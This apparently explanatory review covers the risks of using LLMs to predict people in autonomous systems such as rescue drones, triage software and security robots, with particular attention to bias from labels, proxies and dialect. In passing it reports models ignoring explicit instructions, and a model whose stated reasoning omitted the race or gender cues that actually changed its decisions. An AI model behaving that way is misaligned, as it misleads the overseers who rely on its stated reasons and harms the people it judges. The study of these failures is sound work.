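# Risks of using language models to predict people inside autonomous systems

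## How autonomous systems use language models to predict people

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person approving each step. Many work on or near people, such as a robot in a shared kitchen, drones looking for lost hikers, or software that decides how soon a patient sees a doctor. To act sensibly, these systems need estimates about the people involved, such as where a hiker is heading or how ill a patient is. The part of the system that supplies these estimates is called its human model.

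Since about 2023, designers have been giving that job to large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. The same LLMs run chatbots, but when one serves as a human model, a wrong answer can send the drones to the wrong valley instead of just putting a wrong sentence on a screen.

### Earlier human models

The simplest models of human behaviour are hand-written rules. For example, search planners draw rings around the place where a missing person was last seen and assign lower probabilities farther out. The software in *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (2026) averages several such rules, covering distance, heading and closeness to roads and waterways, into one probability for every 30-metre square. Rules give the same answer every time and anyone can inspect them, but they cover only what their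 author thought of. According to *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (2026), most lost-person models fit one category of person, such as hikers, and make little use of details specific to the case.

Roboticists have also modelled people as rational planners. The program assumes that a person has a goal and takes sensible steps towards it, then reasons backwards from the steps to the goal. This is called a "theory of mind" model, after the psychologists' term for attributing beliefs and desires to others. Its accuracy depends on its assumptions, and *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), which compares methods on a driving task, takes it for granted that those assumptions will be wrong in practice. The alternative was to assume very little and fit a statistical model to recordings of how people behave, but this requires many recordings, which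 are expensive to collect.

LLMs seemed to offer a way to avoid the expense. In *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Zhang and Soh (2023) proposed using them "zero-shot", meaning without any training examples from the task, reasoning that text written by people already contains a lot of information about how people behave. LLMs were also attractive because they can take free text as input. If a distress call mentions a father, a seven-year-old and the sound of running water, a ring model can't use those details until somebody translates them into numbers.

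Emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, gives a rough idea of how much this flexibility helps. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) ran an LLM on 10,030 emergency cases, once with only a prompt and once with added rules (predefined questions, yes-or-no symptoms). With only the prompt, the LLM matched the reference urgency level in 57.5% of cases and rated patients as less urgent than it should have in 13.1%. With the rules, those figures were 42.8% and 29.8%. The rules did make the ratings more consistent. When each of 40 test cases was repeated 20 times, the version with rules gave the same urgency level every time, while the prompt-only version gave its most common answer only 85% of the time. Because both versions contain an LLM, the comparison measures the effect of one set of rules, not how well a good system without an LLM would have done.

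### One search, from clue to drone

*A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose stages are all easy to see, though it has so far run only in simulation. In the simulation, five hikers are missing in a 7 by 7 kilometre wilderness, which the software divides into 784 squares. They are a parent with a seven-year-old, a married couple in their early thirties, and an experienced 22-year-old hiker. A passing hiker last saw them at a fork in the trail at 10 am.

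These clues enter the system as ordinary text. The software adds a terrain map and reference figures, such as a child's speed on a trail (0.4 to 0.7 metres per second). The LLM then writes an analysis of where each person could have got to by now, following an instruction to assume that a group moves at the pace of its slowest member. From that analysis it produces its prediction, a list of up to 50 squares, each with a priority between 0 and 1.

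A conventional program called an optimiser, not the LLM, decides which drone flies where. It takes the highest-priority squares within reach and pairs them with drones so that the longest flight is as short as possible. A drone may leave only if its battery covers the trip out, the search, the trip home and a reserve. The drones' reports then go into the LLM's input for the next round. In one run, the first dispatch found the parent and child after about five minutes, and the system found the last hiker within fifteen.

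The optimiser filters out ground that nobody can cross, but it can't catch a wrong guess that places people on passable ground. About 26% of the LLM's responses prioritised impassable ground, against explicit instructions, and the optimiser removed those squares. With another LLM, Qwen Plus, the figure was 50%, and the drones still found all five hikers in every run. In the run that the paper maps for Qwen Flash, the weakest LLM in the comparison, the first priorities clustered along a short central stretch of trail, away from all three groups. Drones using Qwen Flash searched until they hit the limit of 40 rounds and found 1.6 of the five people on average. Only the drones' own reports can correct a mistake like that, and they are also weak evidence, because the simulated detector misses 45% of the people in dense forest.

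### The notation, and what each replacement loses

Zhang and Soh supply a compact way of writing this down. Call the current situation s, the history of events so far h, and the human property of interest z. For the drones, z is a hiker's location. For a triage program it is how urgently a patient needs care. What the designer wants is

p(z | s, h)

which is the probability of each possible z given the situation and the history. An LLM cannot take in a situation, only a description of one. The system therefore turns s and h into a text, x = f(s, h), and uses the model's own estimate, p(z | x), in place of the quantity it was after. The whole approach is a bet that the two come out close.

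The language model receives a text description of the situation, which always leaves something out. Geometry and shape are hard to put into words. In Zhang and Soh's robot trial, some participants decided whether to trust the robot with a knife by comparing the utensils' handles, which the model did not take into account. A description can also be false. In a small and presumably accidental example from the drone simulation, the clue text describes hikers who have already failed to return by 5 pm, but the simulated search starts at 11 am.

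The risk grows when another language model writes the description. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, checked 100 emergency visit summaries written by GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Of these, 47% left out clinically relevant information and 42% contained invented information. Most errors had little potential for harm, but the omissions clustered in the patient's account of the complaint and the physical examination findings, which triage decisions depend on.

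Language models seldom ask for more information when a description has gaps. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 135 partial patient histories, with four possible actions, one of which was to ask for more information. That was the right choice for 37 of the histories. The best model chose it for 10 of them and the worst for none. The researchers had turned off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning to keep responses fast. When they asked one model, as a separate yes-or-no question, whether more information was needed, it said yes for 36 of the 37, but also for 54 of the 98 histories that were complete enough.

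The system then uses the LLM's estimate in place of the true probability, and that estimate can be wrong even when the description is perfect. The LLM bases its estimate on text by and about people in general, and this patient or this hiker may be different. The estimate also changes with the phrasing of the question.

LLMs produce text, but the system needs a number. Designers can ask a multiple-choice question and read the probability that the model assigns to each answer, or they can ask the model to write out percentages. Some now use "decision models", which return a probability for each predefined category. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) argues that these may be easier to evaluate for medical devices than free text that varies from one answer to the next. A number between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. The drone priorities,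 for example, need not add up to any particular total, and every square outside the top 50 gets exactly zero, although a careful forecaster would never give open ground a probability of zero.

### Intention, trustworthiness and need

The letter z can stand for a person's intention, trustworthiness or need. In *HINT-Plan* (Liu, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026), a model looks at camera images of a person in a simulated home and infers their intention, such as getting two cups into the sink, without trying to forecast each movement on the way. For trustworthiness, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts in which a security robot rates people as a low, medium or high risk and a factory robot decides how far to trust a co-worker. In triage and rescue priority, z is need. These categories can mix. For example,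 the hikers' whereabouts depend on where they meant to go and how far the child could walk.

Predictions of intention, need and trustworthiness differ in how soon errors can be detected. A person's intention usually becomes clear within minutes, when they do the predicted thing or don't. Their need may become clear over hours or days, if somebody records the outcome and passes it back to the system. But if a security robot wrongly judges a visitor untrustworthy and turns them away, nothing that happens afterwards reveals the mistake, so the robot can repeat it indefinitely.

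### Two ways from prediction to action

In the more direct arrangement, the model scores the possible actions and the system chooses the one with the highest score. Azeem and colleagues follow SayCan, a method for choosing robot actions with an LLM. The designer lists the available options in words. Given the instruction i, the system picks the option l with the largest p(l | i), the probability that the LLM assigns to those words as the continuation. (Full SayCan multiplies this by the probability that the robot can carry out the action.) In the rescue test, the prompt describes a robot that assigns priorities, mentions a person, such as "an older adult", and stops just before the priority. The system then gives that person the priority that the LLM rates as the most likely next word out of "low", "medium" and "high".

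Security video can go through a similar process. In *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025) had one model describe a clip in words and a second score how well the description supported each label, such as fighting or normal. The system then chose the best-supported label. An operator can look for a new kind of incident just by adding a label. On a set of fight videos, four small models with no training on the task were 82 to 86% accurate, with false positive rates from 8.5 to 24.5%. In Lasky's *Security Will Be Agentic* (2026), an executive of the security firm Ambient.ai describes how vendors want to move from raising alerts to assessing threats.

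The other arrangement keeps prediction and choice apart. The model estimates z, and a planner picks the action a with the highest expected reward:

choose the a that maximises Σ p(z | x) · r(a, z), summed over every possible z

Here r(a, z) is how good action a turns out to be if z is true. Zhang and Soh use a longer version that adds up rewards over many steps.

In a hypothetical example, a model gives a patient a 20% chance of having an emergency. Seeing the patient immediately carries a loss of 1, in scarce staff time, whether or not there is an emergency. Waiting carries a loss of 50 if there is an emergency and 0 if there isn't. The expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 50 = 10, so a planner that minimizes expected loss has the patient seen immediately. A system that acts only on the most likely label, "no emergency" at 80%, makes the patient wait. Both systems use the same prediction,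 but the second has no way to account for a missed emergency being far worse than an unnecessary immediate visit.

The evidence so far favours using the language model to predict people and a separate planner to choose actions. When Zhang and colleagues let the LLM assign drones directly, the system completed two of five missions, compared with all five when an optimiser assigned them. When they kept the optimiser but removed the written analysis of how the hikers would move, the system completed one. However, they ran each version only five times, on a single map. Liu and colleagues also found that separating the two worked better for the household robot, in 2,400 trials per method. The robot succeeded in 69.7% of trials when a conventional planner worked from the inferred human goal and 35.5% when the model wrote the plan itself. Giving the planner the person's true goal raised success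 to 96.4%, so most of the remaining failures began with a misprediction.

That last result should be read with caution because the final check compared each plan with the person's true goal, which a robot in a real home would not know. Also, neither system computes the full sum above. The household planner treats one inferred goal as certain, even when the model rates it only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

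### Terms for the errors

A misprediction is a prediction about a person that turns out wrong, whether or not the system acts on it. A false alarm is a prediction of a threat or need that doesn't exist, and a miss is a failure to predict one that does. Reducing one often increases the other. For example, *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, 2026) projects that AI-assisted triage could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits, but 45 to 120 more false alarms. These are scenario estimates that nobody has yet observed in a hospital.

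The base rate is how common the predicted outcome is among the people assessed. If one clip in a thousand shows a fight, even the lowest false-positive rate in the surveillance test, 8.5%, would produce about 85 false alarms for every real fight.

Predictions are well calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration is less valuable than it sounds. In the test by You and colleagues, a formula that used no information about the patient and always returned the average frequencies was better calibrated than all five models.

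A proxy is something easy to observe that stands in for what matters. For example, arrival by ambulance is a proxy for severity of illness. Sensors don't record intentions or needs directly, so the text the model receives consists mostly of proxies.

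## How personal details and proxies distort a prediction

Descriptions of people often contain more information than the task needs. A customer may mention their religion to a service robot, a manager may send the robot to "the Chinese customer", or a vision program may guess someone's age and ethnicity from a camera image and add the guess to the description. The guess may be wrong. Azeem and colleagues warn that software inferring nationality from appearance could list a Black British person as Jamaican or Nigerian before the language model makes any prediction.

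Personal details and proxies can distort a prediction in three ways. In a label effect, a word for the person's identity, such as "Muslim" or "deaf", changes the answer although it has no bearing on the question. In a stand-in effect, a dialect, college or postcode reveals the person's group and changes the answer, even though nobody names the group. In a wrong-target error, the system predicts a substitute for what matters, such as the money spent on a patient instead of how ill the patient was, because the records contain only the substitute.

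These errors need different fixes. Deleting the word "Muslim" removes the effect of that label but leaves in place dialect that can reveal a person's group. Deleting details doesn't help if the system is built to predict the wrong thing.

### Label effects in an early robot test

Azeem and colleagues measured the effect of labels with the unfinished prompts described earlier, such as "I judge the risk level of an Iraqi person to be". Each prompt gave the model only a robot's job and a person described in a word or two. Three of the prompts covered security risk, rescue priority and trust in a factory co-worker.

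The researchers put descriptions of people into each prompt: nine of gender, twelve of ethnicity or race, thirty of nationality or region, seven of religion, eight of age, and nine of disabilities and conditions such as blindness and ADHD. They also included comparison terms such as "able-bodied" and "normal", and some offensive terms, because people may use offensive terms when they talk to robots.

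For each description, the researchers recorded the probabilities of "low", "medium" and "high", which don't change between runs. They tested GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), which robotics researchers used widely at the time, and Mistral 7B, a small open model that can run on local hardware. They counted "high" as the harmful answer for security and "low" for rescue and trust.

| Harmful answer | Probability from GPT-3.5 | Probability from Mistral 7B |
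|---|---|---|
| "High" security risk | Near 0 for almost everyone; about 0.5 for "Iraqi" and 0.35 for "adult" | About 0.4 on average; 0.7 or more for "Palestinian", "Muslim" and "Middle-Eastern" |
| "Low" rescue priority | About 0.1 on average; 0.7 or more for "white", "atheist", "normal", "able-bodied", "nondisabled", "cisgender man" and "cisgender woman" | About 0.4 on average; 0.7 or more for "cisgender man" |
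| "Low" trust | 0.7 or more for "mute" and "Gypsy"; also the likeliest answer for "blind" and "paralyzed" | About 0.35 for nearly everyone; above 0.5 for "man" and "adult" |

In the security test, Mistral 7B also gave "high" a probability of at least 0.5 for Black, Arab, Jewish and deaf people and for trans women. The lowest probabilities were for Japanese, British and European people. The prompts didn't describe anyone's actions, so the whole difference came from the group label.

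In the rescue results, the models mostly did the opposite, giving low priority to socially dominant groups. Azeem and colleagues regard this as largely positive, because disabled people and ethnic minorities often face greater danger in a disaster. But a trapped white or able-bodied person rated "low" instead of "medium" waits longer for no good reason. The pattern also had exceptions, with Mistral 7B giving "low" a probability of at least 0.5 for Indian, Kenyan and Buddhist people.

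Mistral 7B's trust figures show how a system can turn a tiny difference in probability into a firm decision. A probability of 0.35 is close to an even split among three options. "Low" was the most likely word for Black, Nigerian, Chinese and American people, among others, so a robot that acts on the most likely word would distrust them while trusting someone with an almost identical score.

The word used for a group could also change a model's output. "Gypsy" and "Romani" refer to the same people, and many Romani people consider "Gypsy" a slur. GPT-3.5 gave low trust to "Gypsy" but not to "Romani". When choosing which of two hotel guests to help, it preferred a white guest to a "Gypsy" guest, but a "Romani" guest to a white guest. It showed the same kind of difference between "African-American" and "Black" guests. However, Mistral 7B rated both "Gypsy" and "Romani" people as high security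 risks, so a politer word doesn't reliably prevent unfavorable treatment.

The researchers compared the two models by scoring how evenly each one spread its harmful answers across groups, with 100% meaning perfectly even. Mistral 7B scored at least 61% on everything, while GPT-3.5 scored 20% or less on parts of the security and rescue tests. The score doesn't measure how common the harmful answers are, so GPT-3.5's much lower scores don't necessarily make it the worse model. A model that gives "high risk" a probability of 1% for one group and 0.1% for another scores as less even than one that gives 40% and 30%, though the second model is far more likely to give the harmful answer for either group.

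Each test used a single wording, and a real patrol robot would have some information about what the person was doing. The results on personal descriptions come only from GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, and nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 half because OpenAI has withdrawn access to the model. The researchers tested harmful commands separately on four chatbots. A journal published the study in November 2025, and King's College London announced in *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) that such robots are "currently unsafe" for general use.

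### Newer models and fuller cases

Testing a label inside a complete case is closer to real use. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read transcripts of invented emergency calls and assign each one of five priority levels. They wrote fifteen calls in two versions each. In the religion and race calls, one version included a sign such as a hijab or the words "Black man" and the other left it out. In the gender calls, one version had a man where the other had a woman. Each model read every version 30 times in each of two languages, which produced 19,800 answers in total.

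In six calls about violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, the label made an average difference of only 0.015 of a priority level. In the nine less clear-cut calls, about things like loitering or an abandoned bag, the average difference was 0.207. All 34 combinations of model, call and language in which the priority shifted by half a level or more came from the less clear-cut calls.

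Probability theory partly explains this pattern. Suppose a label moves a forecaster's starting estimate of danger from 10% to 20%. Evidence a thousand times more likely in dangerous cases than in harmless ones would then raise both estimates above 99%. Evidence only twice as likely in dangerous cases would raise them to 18% without the label and 33% with it. The label therefore matters most when the other evidence is weak, which is also when a system most needs a prediction. Azeem and colleagues' prompts are the extreme case, because they contained nothing except the label.

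The direction of the shifts is harder to explain. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority of the abandoned-bag call by 0.39 of a level in English. Similar signs lowered the priority of a call about a man with a backpack standing near a monument, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the drop was 1.67 levels. When a caller was being followed home, describing the follower as a Black man lowered the call's priority by 0.22 of a level, which delays help for the caller if the follower is dangerous. Training against racial bias may have overcorrected, but the experiment couldn't test that.

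Average shifts ranged from 0.03 of a level for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.27 for DeepSeek V3.2. Gender effects were about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while race effects were about half as large. The statistics are less reliable than they look because the researchers had turned off the models' randomness, so the 30 runs were really ten phrasings repeated three times. The fifteen invented calls are also a small sample of what dispatchers hear.

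Labels also affect software agents that act for a user. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 invented personas and had it choose between two reasonable actions in everyday situations. GPT-5.4 picked a formal channel, such as an online booking portal, 39.9% of the time when the persona was described as Native American or Pacific Islander, and 57.4% of the time when the persona was described as White, Black or Asian. An agent with the same tendency might text a childcare provider when its user would have wanted a confirmed booking.

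The researchers collected 506 such situations, but that number is a poor measure of how common the problem is because they were searching for differences. They tested 804 pairings of an activity with race, gender or politics, and rewrote a situation up to three times if no difference appeared. With four tries at the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone could produce up to about 150 of the 506. Chance is unlikely to explain the remaining few hundred.

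### The paired-description test

Guey and colleagues used a paired-description test, which gives a model the same case twice with one personal detail changed. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, applied a careful version to ten open models that rated the urgency of 352 children's emergency visits. Their scale runs from 1, the most urgent, to 5. If y(x) is the rating for description x, and c is the added detail, the shift is

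y(x + c) − y(x)

and a positive shift means that the detail made the child seem less urgent. A sound test takes several steps.

1. Record the model's answer to each case without the detail.
2. Add one detail and change nothing else. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) shows the difficulty with changing more. Its navigation robot has one user called Tom, who is 25 and Asian, and another called Mary, who is 55 and American. If the robot plans them different routes, the cause could be any of these details.
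3. Add the contrasting detail to another copy. A note that the family needed an interpreter changed 25.9% of the ratings by Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model. That sounds alarming until one sees that a note saying they spoke English changed 19.0%. Much of the movement apparently came from adding any note at all.
4. Run identical text several times to measure random variation. One medical model gave the same rating in all five runs for only 3.7% of cases, and the researchers dropped it from the comparison.
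5. Count shifts in each direction separately. With the interpreter note, Qwen2.5-7B rated 17.1% of the children as more urgent than before, against 4.8% with the English note. It rated 8.8% as less urgent, against 14.2%.
6. Add something that should change the answer. A model that rated every child the same would pass all the earlier steps. The steadiest model in the study, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training on triage cases, changed its rating for only 5.3% of the personal and background details. But when the researchers added that the child was having a seizure, it raised the urgency every time.

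Some shifts in the rating are legitimate. An ambulance crew's advance call to the hospital may be evidence of severe illness, but a child's race shouldn't affect the rating. Aljohani and colleagues therefore call every shift "sensitivity" and reserve "potential bias" for shifts that the medical facts can't justify. Someone with knowledge of the field has to decide which shifts those are.

A well-run test shows that a detail changed a particular model's answer in a particular setting, but researchers need to know what happened to the person afterwards to tell which answer was right, the one with the detail or the one without it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) mentions a triage audit that checked patients' outcomes and found harmful changes from details such as homelessness and psychiatric history, but not from race.

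In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding a demographic phrase changed 20.3% of 5,400 answers to clinical questions. The paper warns that this stress test is deliberately artificial, so the result doesn't show how often personal details cause errors in practice.

Passing a bias test in one setting is weak evidence that a model will pass in another. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to screen job applicants and told them not to discriminate. With a short, simple prompt, Mistral Small 24B treated Black and white applicants almost equally. When the researchers added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, the interview rate was 11 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for white applicants. A robot maker that tests its model for predicting people on one-line descriptions could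 miss an effect that appears once the system adds maps, site rules and a mission briefing.

### When an innocent detail gives the group away

Names and labels are easy to find and swap, but the way a person speaks is harder to isolate and can matter more. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5, yes-or-no questions about short texts. Some texts differed only in a person's name. Others presented the same content in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar.

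Names associated with Black people had small effects on most answers, and they raised the share of people the models considered hireable by 3 percentage points. The dialect lowered that share by 31 points. It also made the models 15 points more likely to say that a message expressed anger and 77 points less likely to call its tone professional. The tone result is the least surprising, because that question is partly about the language itself. The anger result matters more for a system that reads distress calls or patients' complaints in the speakers' own words.

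An audit that only swapped names would have found a small advantage for Black applicants and missed a much larger disadvantage for people who write in the dialect. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to notice. The dialect experiment used only 35 pairs of texts, all American, so the exact effect sizes may not carry over to other speakers.

Karvonen and Marks found a proxy effect in anonymised résumés. They took otherwise identical résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college such as Howard University or from a mostly white one such as Georgetown. Several models favoured the applicants from the historically Black colleges. A college also signals prestige and location, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the models had inferred race. Better evidence that they had is that the gap shrank when the researchers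 suppressed the models' internal representation of race.

The models' explanations did not reveal this bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision when they changed the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. A supervisor who reads only the stated reasons for a prediction would miss this kind of bias.

### Predicting what the records contain

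A system can ignore identity and still treat groups unequally if it predicts the wrong thing. In a classic example that predates LLMs, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

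A health care program that used cost as a proxy for medical need rated Black patients as healthier than they were. The health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Cost is a tempting proxy because many data sets include it and it needs no cleaning, as Obermeyer notes in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

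Better prediction wouldn't have helped, as a hypothetical example shows. Two patients each have a need of 10. One gets all the care they need, which costs 10 units of money, while the other can get only 60% of it, which costs 6. A program that predicts both costs perfectly and offers help to everyone with a predicted cost above 8 will reject the second patient. Deleting race from the data doesn't change this, because the target is cost, which is already lower for the patient who got less care. The program could also pass a paired-description test, since swapping the patient's stated race might not change the predicted cost.

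LLMs can have the same problem when developers train or check them against records of human decisions. The most consistent model in Aljohani and colleagues' test was trained on about 117,000 cases that nurses had rated for urgency. Earlier studies had found that such ratings differ by patients' sex, race, language and insurance. A model can therefore reproduce nurses' mistakes and still look accurate, because its accuracy is measured against the same ratings. Security records are an even weaker basis for training, since a database may contain arrests and past alarms but not what people intended.

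### Deleting personal details

One way to reduce label effects is to remove identity from the description before the model reads it, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. This helps somewhat, since *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) reports that explicit mentions of gender and background influenced decisions more than names alone did. But *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes the approach as generally insufficient, because details such as location can still reveal the removed information.

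Removing the most revealing details one by one may not be enough either. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) explains that several details can each look harmless and still identify a group together. Suppose half of every community visits a clinic in the morning and half in the evening. Members of one community come by bus in the morning and by car in the evening, and everyone else does the reverse. Neither the vehicle nor the hour alone reveals whether someone belongs to that community, but the two together always do. An LLM has learned a vast number of these associations and may pick up combinations that a designer might not think to check.

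Another program could rewrite people's words in standard English to hide their dialect, but it could also introduce omissions and inventions like those Kornblith found in machine-written emergency summaries. A distress call may also contain a phrase that only makes sense in its original wording.

Telling the model to ignore identity is easier but unreliable. Aljohani and colleagues' prompt listed race, language, insurance and housing among the factors that must not affect the rating, but the ratings still shifted. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring test, anti-discrimination instructions worked with simple prompts but failed with realistic ones.

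Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the model's internal calculations. While an LLM processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared the average lists for texts about Black and white people, and the difference gave them a direction, u, that tracked race. If v is the list for a new text, the edit replaces it with

v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far the text lies along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves every text to that midpoint and leaves the rest of the representation unchanged. A second edit does the same for gender. The remaining gaps in interview rates were usually under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5, while scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model over the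 internet can't apply it. It has not been tested in a robot or a triage system.

Personal details often improve a prediction, although all these remedies assume that they make it worse. In the simulated drone search, the software used the walking speed of a seven-year-old to work out how far the parent and child could have gone. Without the child's age, the drones might have searched too far along the trail. A wheelchair user on the third floor of a burning building may need help sooner than a neighbour who can take the stairs.

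Common fairness tests tend to overlook cases where group differences matter. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 sets of test questions for language models and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences. They wrote 16,000 new questions, half of which have a correct answer that depends on the group, such as whether an employer that bans headwear must make an exception for a hijab or for a baseball cap. Some existing methods for reducing bias made models worse at recognising when a difference mattered. Wang and colleagues score the ability to recognise relevant differences separately from the ability to avoid inventing irrelevant ones, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

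Keeping the label is also risky, because a model may apply it too broadly. When Azeem and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a disabled and a nondisabled person to carry a heavy box, it almost always chose the nondisabled person. It did much the same for cooking dinner, whether or not the disability would make cooking harder.

In rescue and triage, it is often better to replace the label with what it means for the task. Rescuers who read "cannot hear a loudspeaker" know to use lights, and those who read "cannot use stairs" know to bring a carrying chair, without being prompted to guess about the person's competence or character. This works only if somebody knows these facts. Blindness ranges from partial to total, and an emergency caller may know only that a neighbour is blind. Deleting "blind" would then remove the only warning the rescuers have.

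## Why predictions are least reliable for unusual people

A prediction can be wrong even when the description of the person is accurate and free of irrelevant labels, because the person doesn't behave as most people do. An atypical person is someone whose behaviour, body, speech or circumstances are rare in the data the model learned from. Whether someone is atypical depends as much on the data as on the person. Tens of millions of people speak Yoruba, a West African language, but an emergency caller who speaks it is atypical for a model trained mostly on English.

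### The pull towards the average

In a hypothetical example, a self-driving car has to estimate how fast a pedestrian will cross the road. Pedestrians walk at an average speed of μ, and the car's evidence about this one, perhaps a short description of a camera image, suggests a speed of e. Under standard statistical assumptions, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is

μ + w(e − μ)

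Here w is the share of the variation in the evidence that comes from real differences between people rather than noise. The car predicts e when the evidence has no noise (w = 1) and the average for everyone when the evidence is all noise (w = 0).

Suppose the average walking speed is 4 km/h, the weight w on evidence about the individual is 0.3, and that evidence is exactly right. A pedestrian who walks at 3.8 km/h gets a prediction of 3.94 km/h, which is close enough. But someone with a walking frame who moves at 1 km/h gets a prediction of 3.1 km/h. The car therefore predicts that this person will finish a 12-metre crossing in 14 seconds, when they need 43.

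The car's method is sensible, given how poor the evidence is. Giving the evidence more weight would increase the average error over all pedestrians, which is low because most people walk at ordinary speeds. But the prediction for each person is typically off by (1 − w) times the difference between their speed and the average, where w is the weight given to the evidence, so the errors are largest for the most unusual people. Search software has the same problem with missing people who behave unusually.

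An LLM doesn't apply this formula, but its training has a similar effect. The model learns to give each continuation a probability that matches how often it follows similar text. If nine in ten people who fit a description do the same thing, a well-trained model correctly gives that behaviour a probability of 90%. But a system that keeps only the most likely answer will predict that behaviour for all ten.

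Training a model to follow instructions can make it worse at predicting how people answer divisive questions. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well LLMs predicted groups' answers to questions from 20 datasets. A score of 100 means a perfect match with the real spread of answers, and 0 means no better than giving every option the same probability. The researchers compared 13 models before and after the training. On questions where most people agreed, it improved scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions the training made predictions worse. The researchers' explanation is that the training rewards a single best answer, so the model stops giving weight to less common ones.

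A model's default answer can also differ from the human average. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, had models answer classic psychology questions as particular people would. In one question, people are offered a vaccine that carries its own risk, and about 45% typically refuse it. With five of the models, the refusal rate was between 0.2% and 9.4%. Those models' predictions were closer to the textbook answer than to people's actual answers.

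### Digital twins of real people

A digital twin is an LLM given detailed information about a real person and asked to answer as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) tested such twins at Columbia University. Participants had already spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers put each person's answers in GPT-4.1's prompt to create a twin. They then ran 19 new studies and compared each person's answers with the twin's on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

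The accuracy score is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. For example, a twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
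|---|---|---|
| More than 500 of the person's own answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is close to the 0.75 that a program would score by always choosing the midpoint, if people's answers were spread evenly across the scale. The correlation is more informative. At about 0.20, it means that differences between the twins account for only about 4% of the variation between the people.

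The 500 answers improved the correlation but barely changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. With the full answers, it might predict 3 and 5. Both predictions are still one point off, but they are in the right order. The correct order would help a system that only ranks people, but not one that compares each person with a fixed threshold.

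The twins also varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was 17.5% of the scale away from the answer the model gave without any information about the person, and 25.2% away from the person's real answer. The personal information changed the model's answers, but too little or in the wrong direction.

Digital twins were least accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, and for those whose political views or religious attendance were far from moderate. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and all the participants were American. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in predictions about whole groups. Asking models about people with a particular level of religious practice, instead of the general population, lowered scores by 9.9 points. Scores fell by 5.0 points for political groups and by less than 2 for age and gender groups.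 These drops are probably near the worst case because the researchers picked questions on which groups differ most. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of similar work, reports that models may also be less accurate for older people and historically disadvantaged groups.

Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation from any setup was only 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Models released since then may do better.

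### Errors at the ends of the scale

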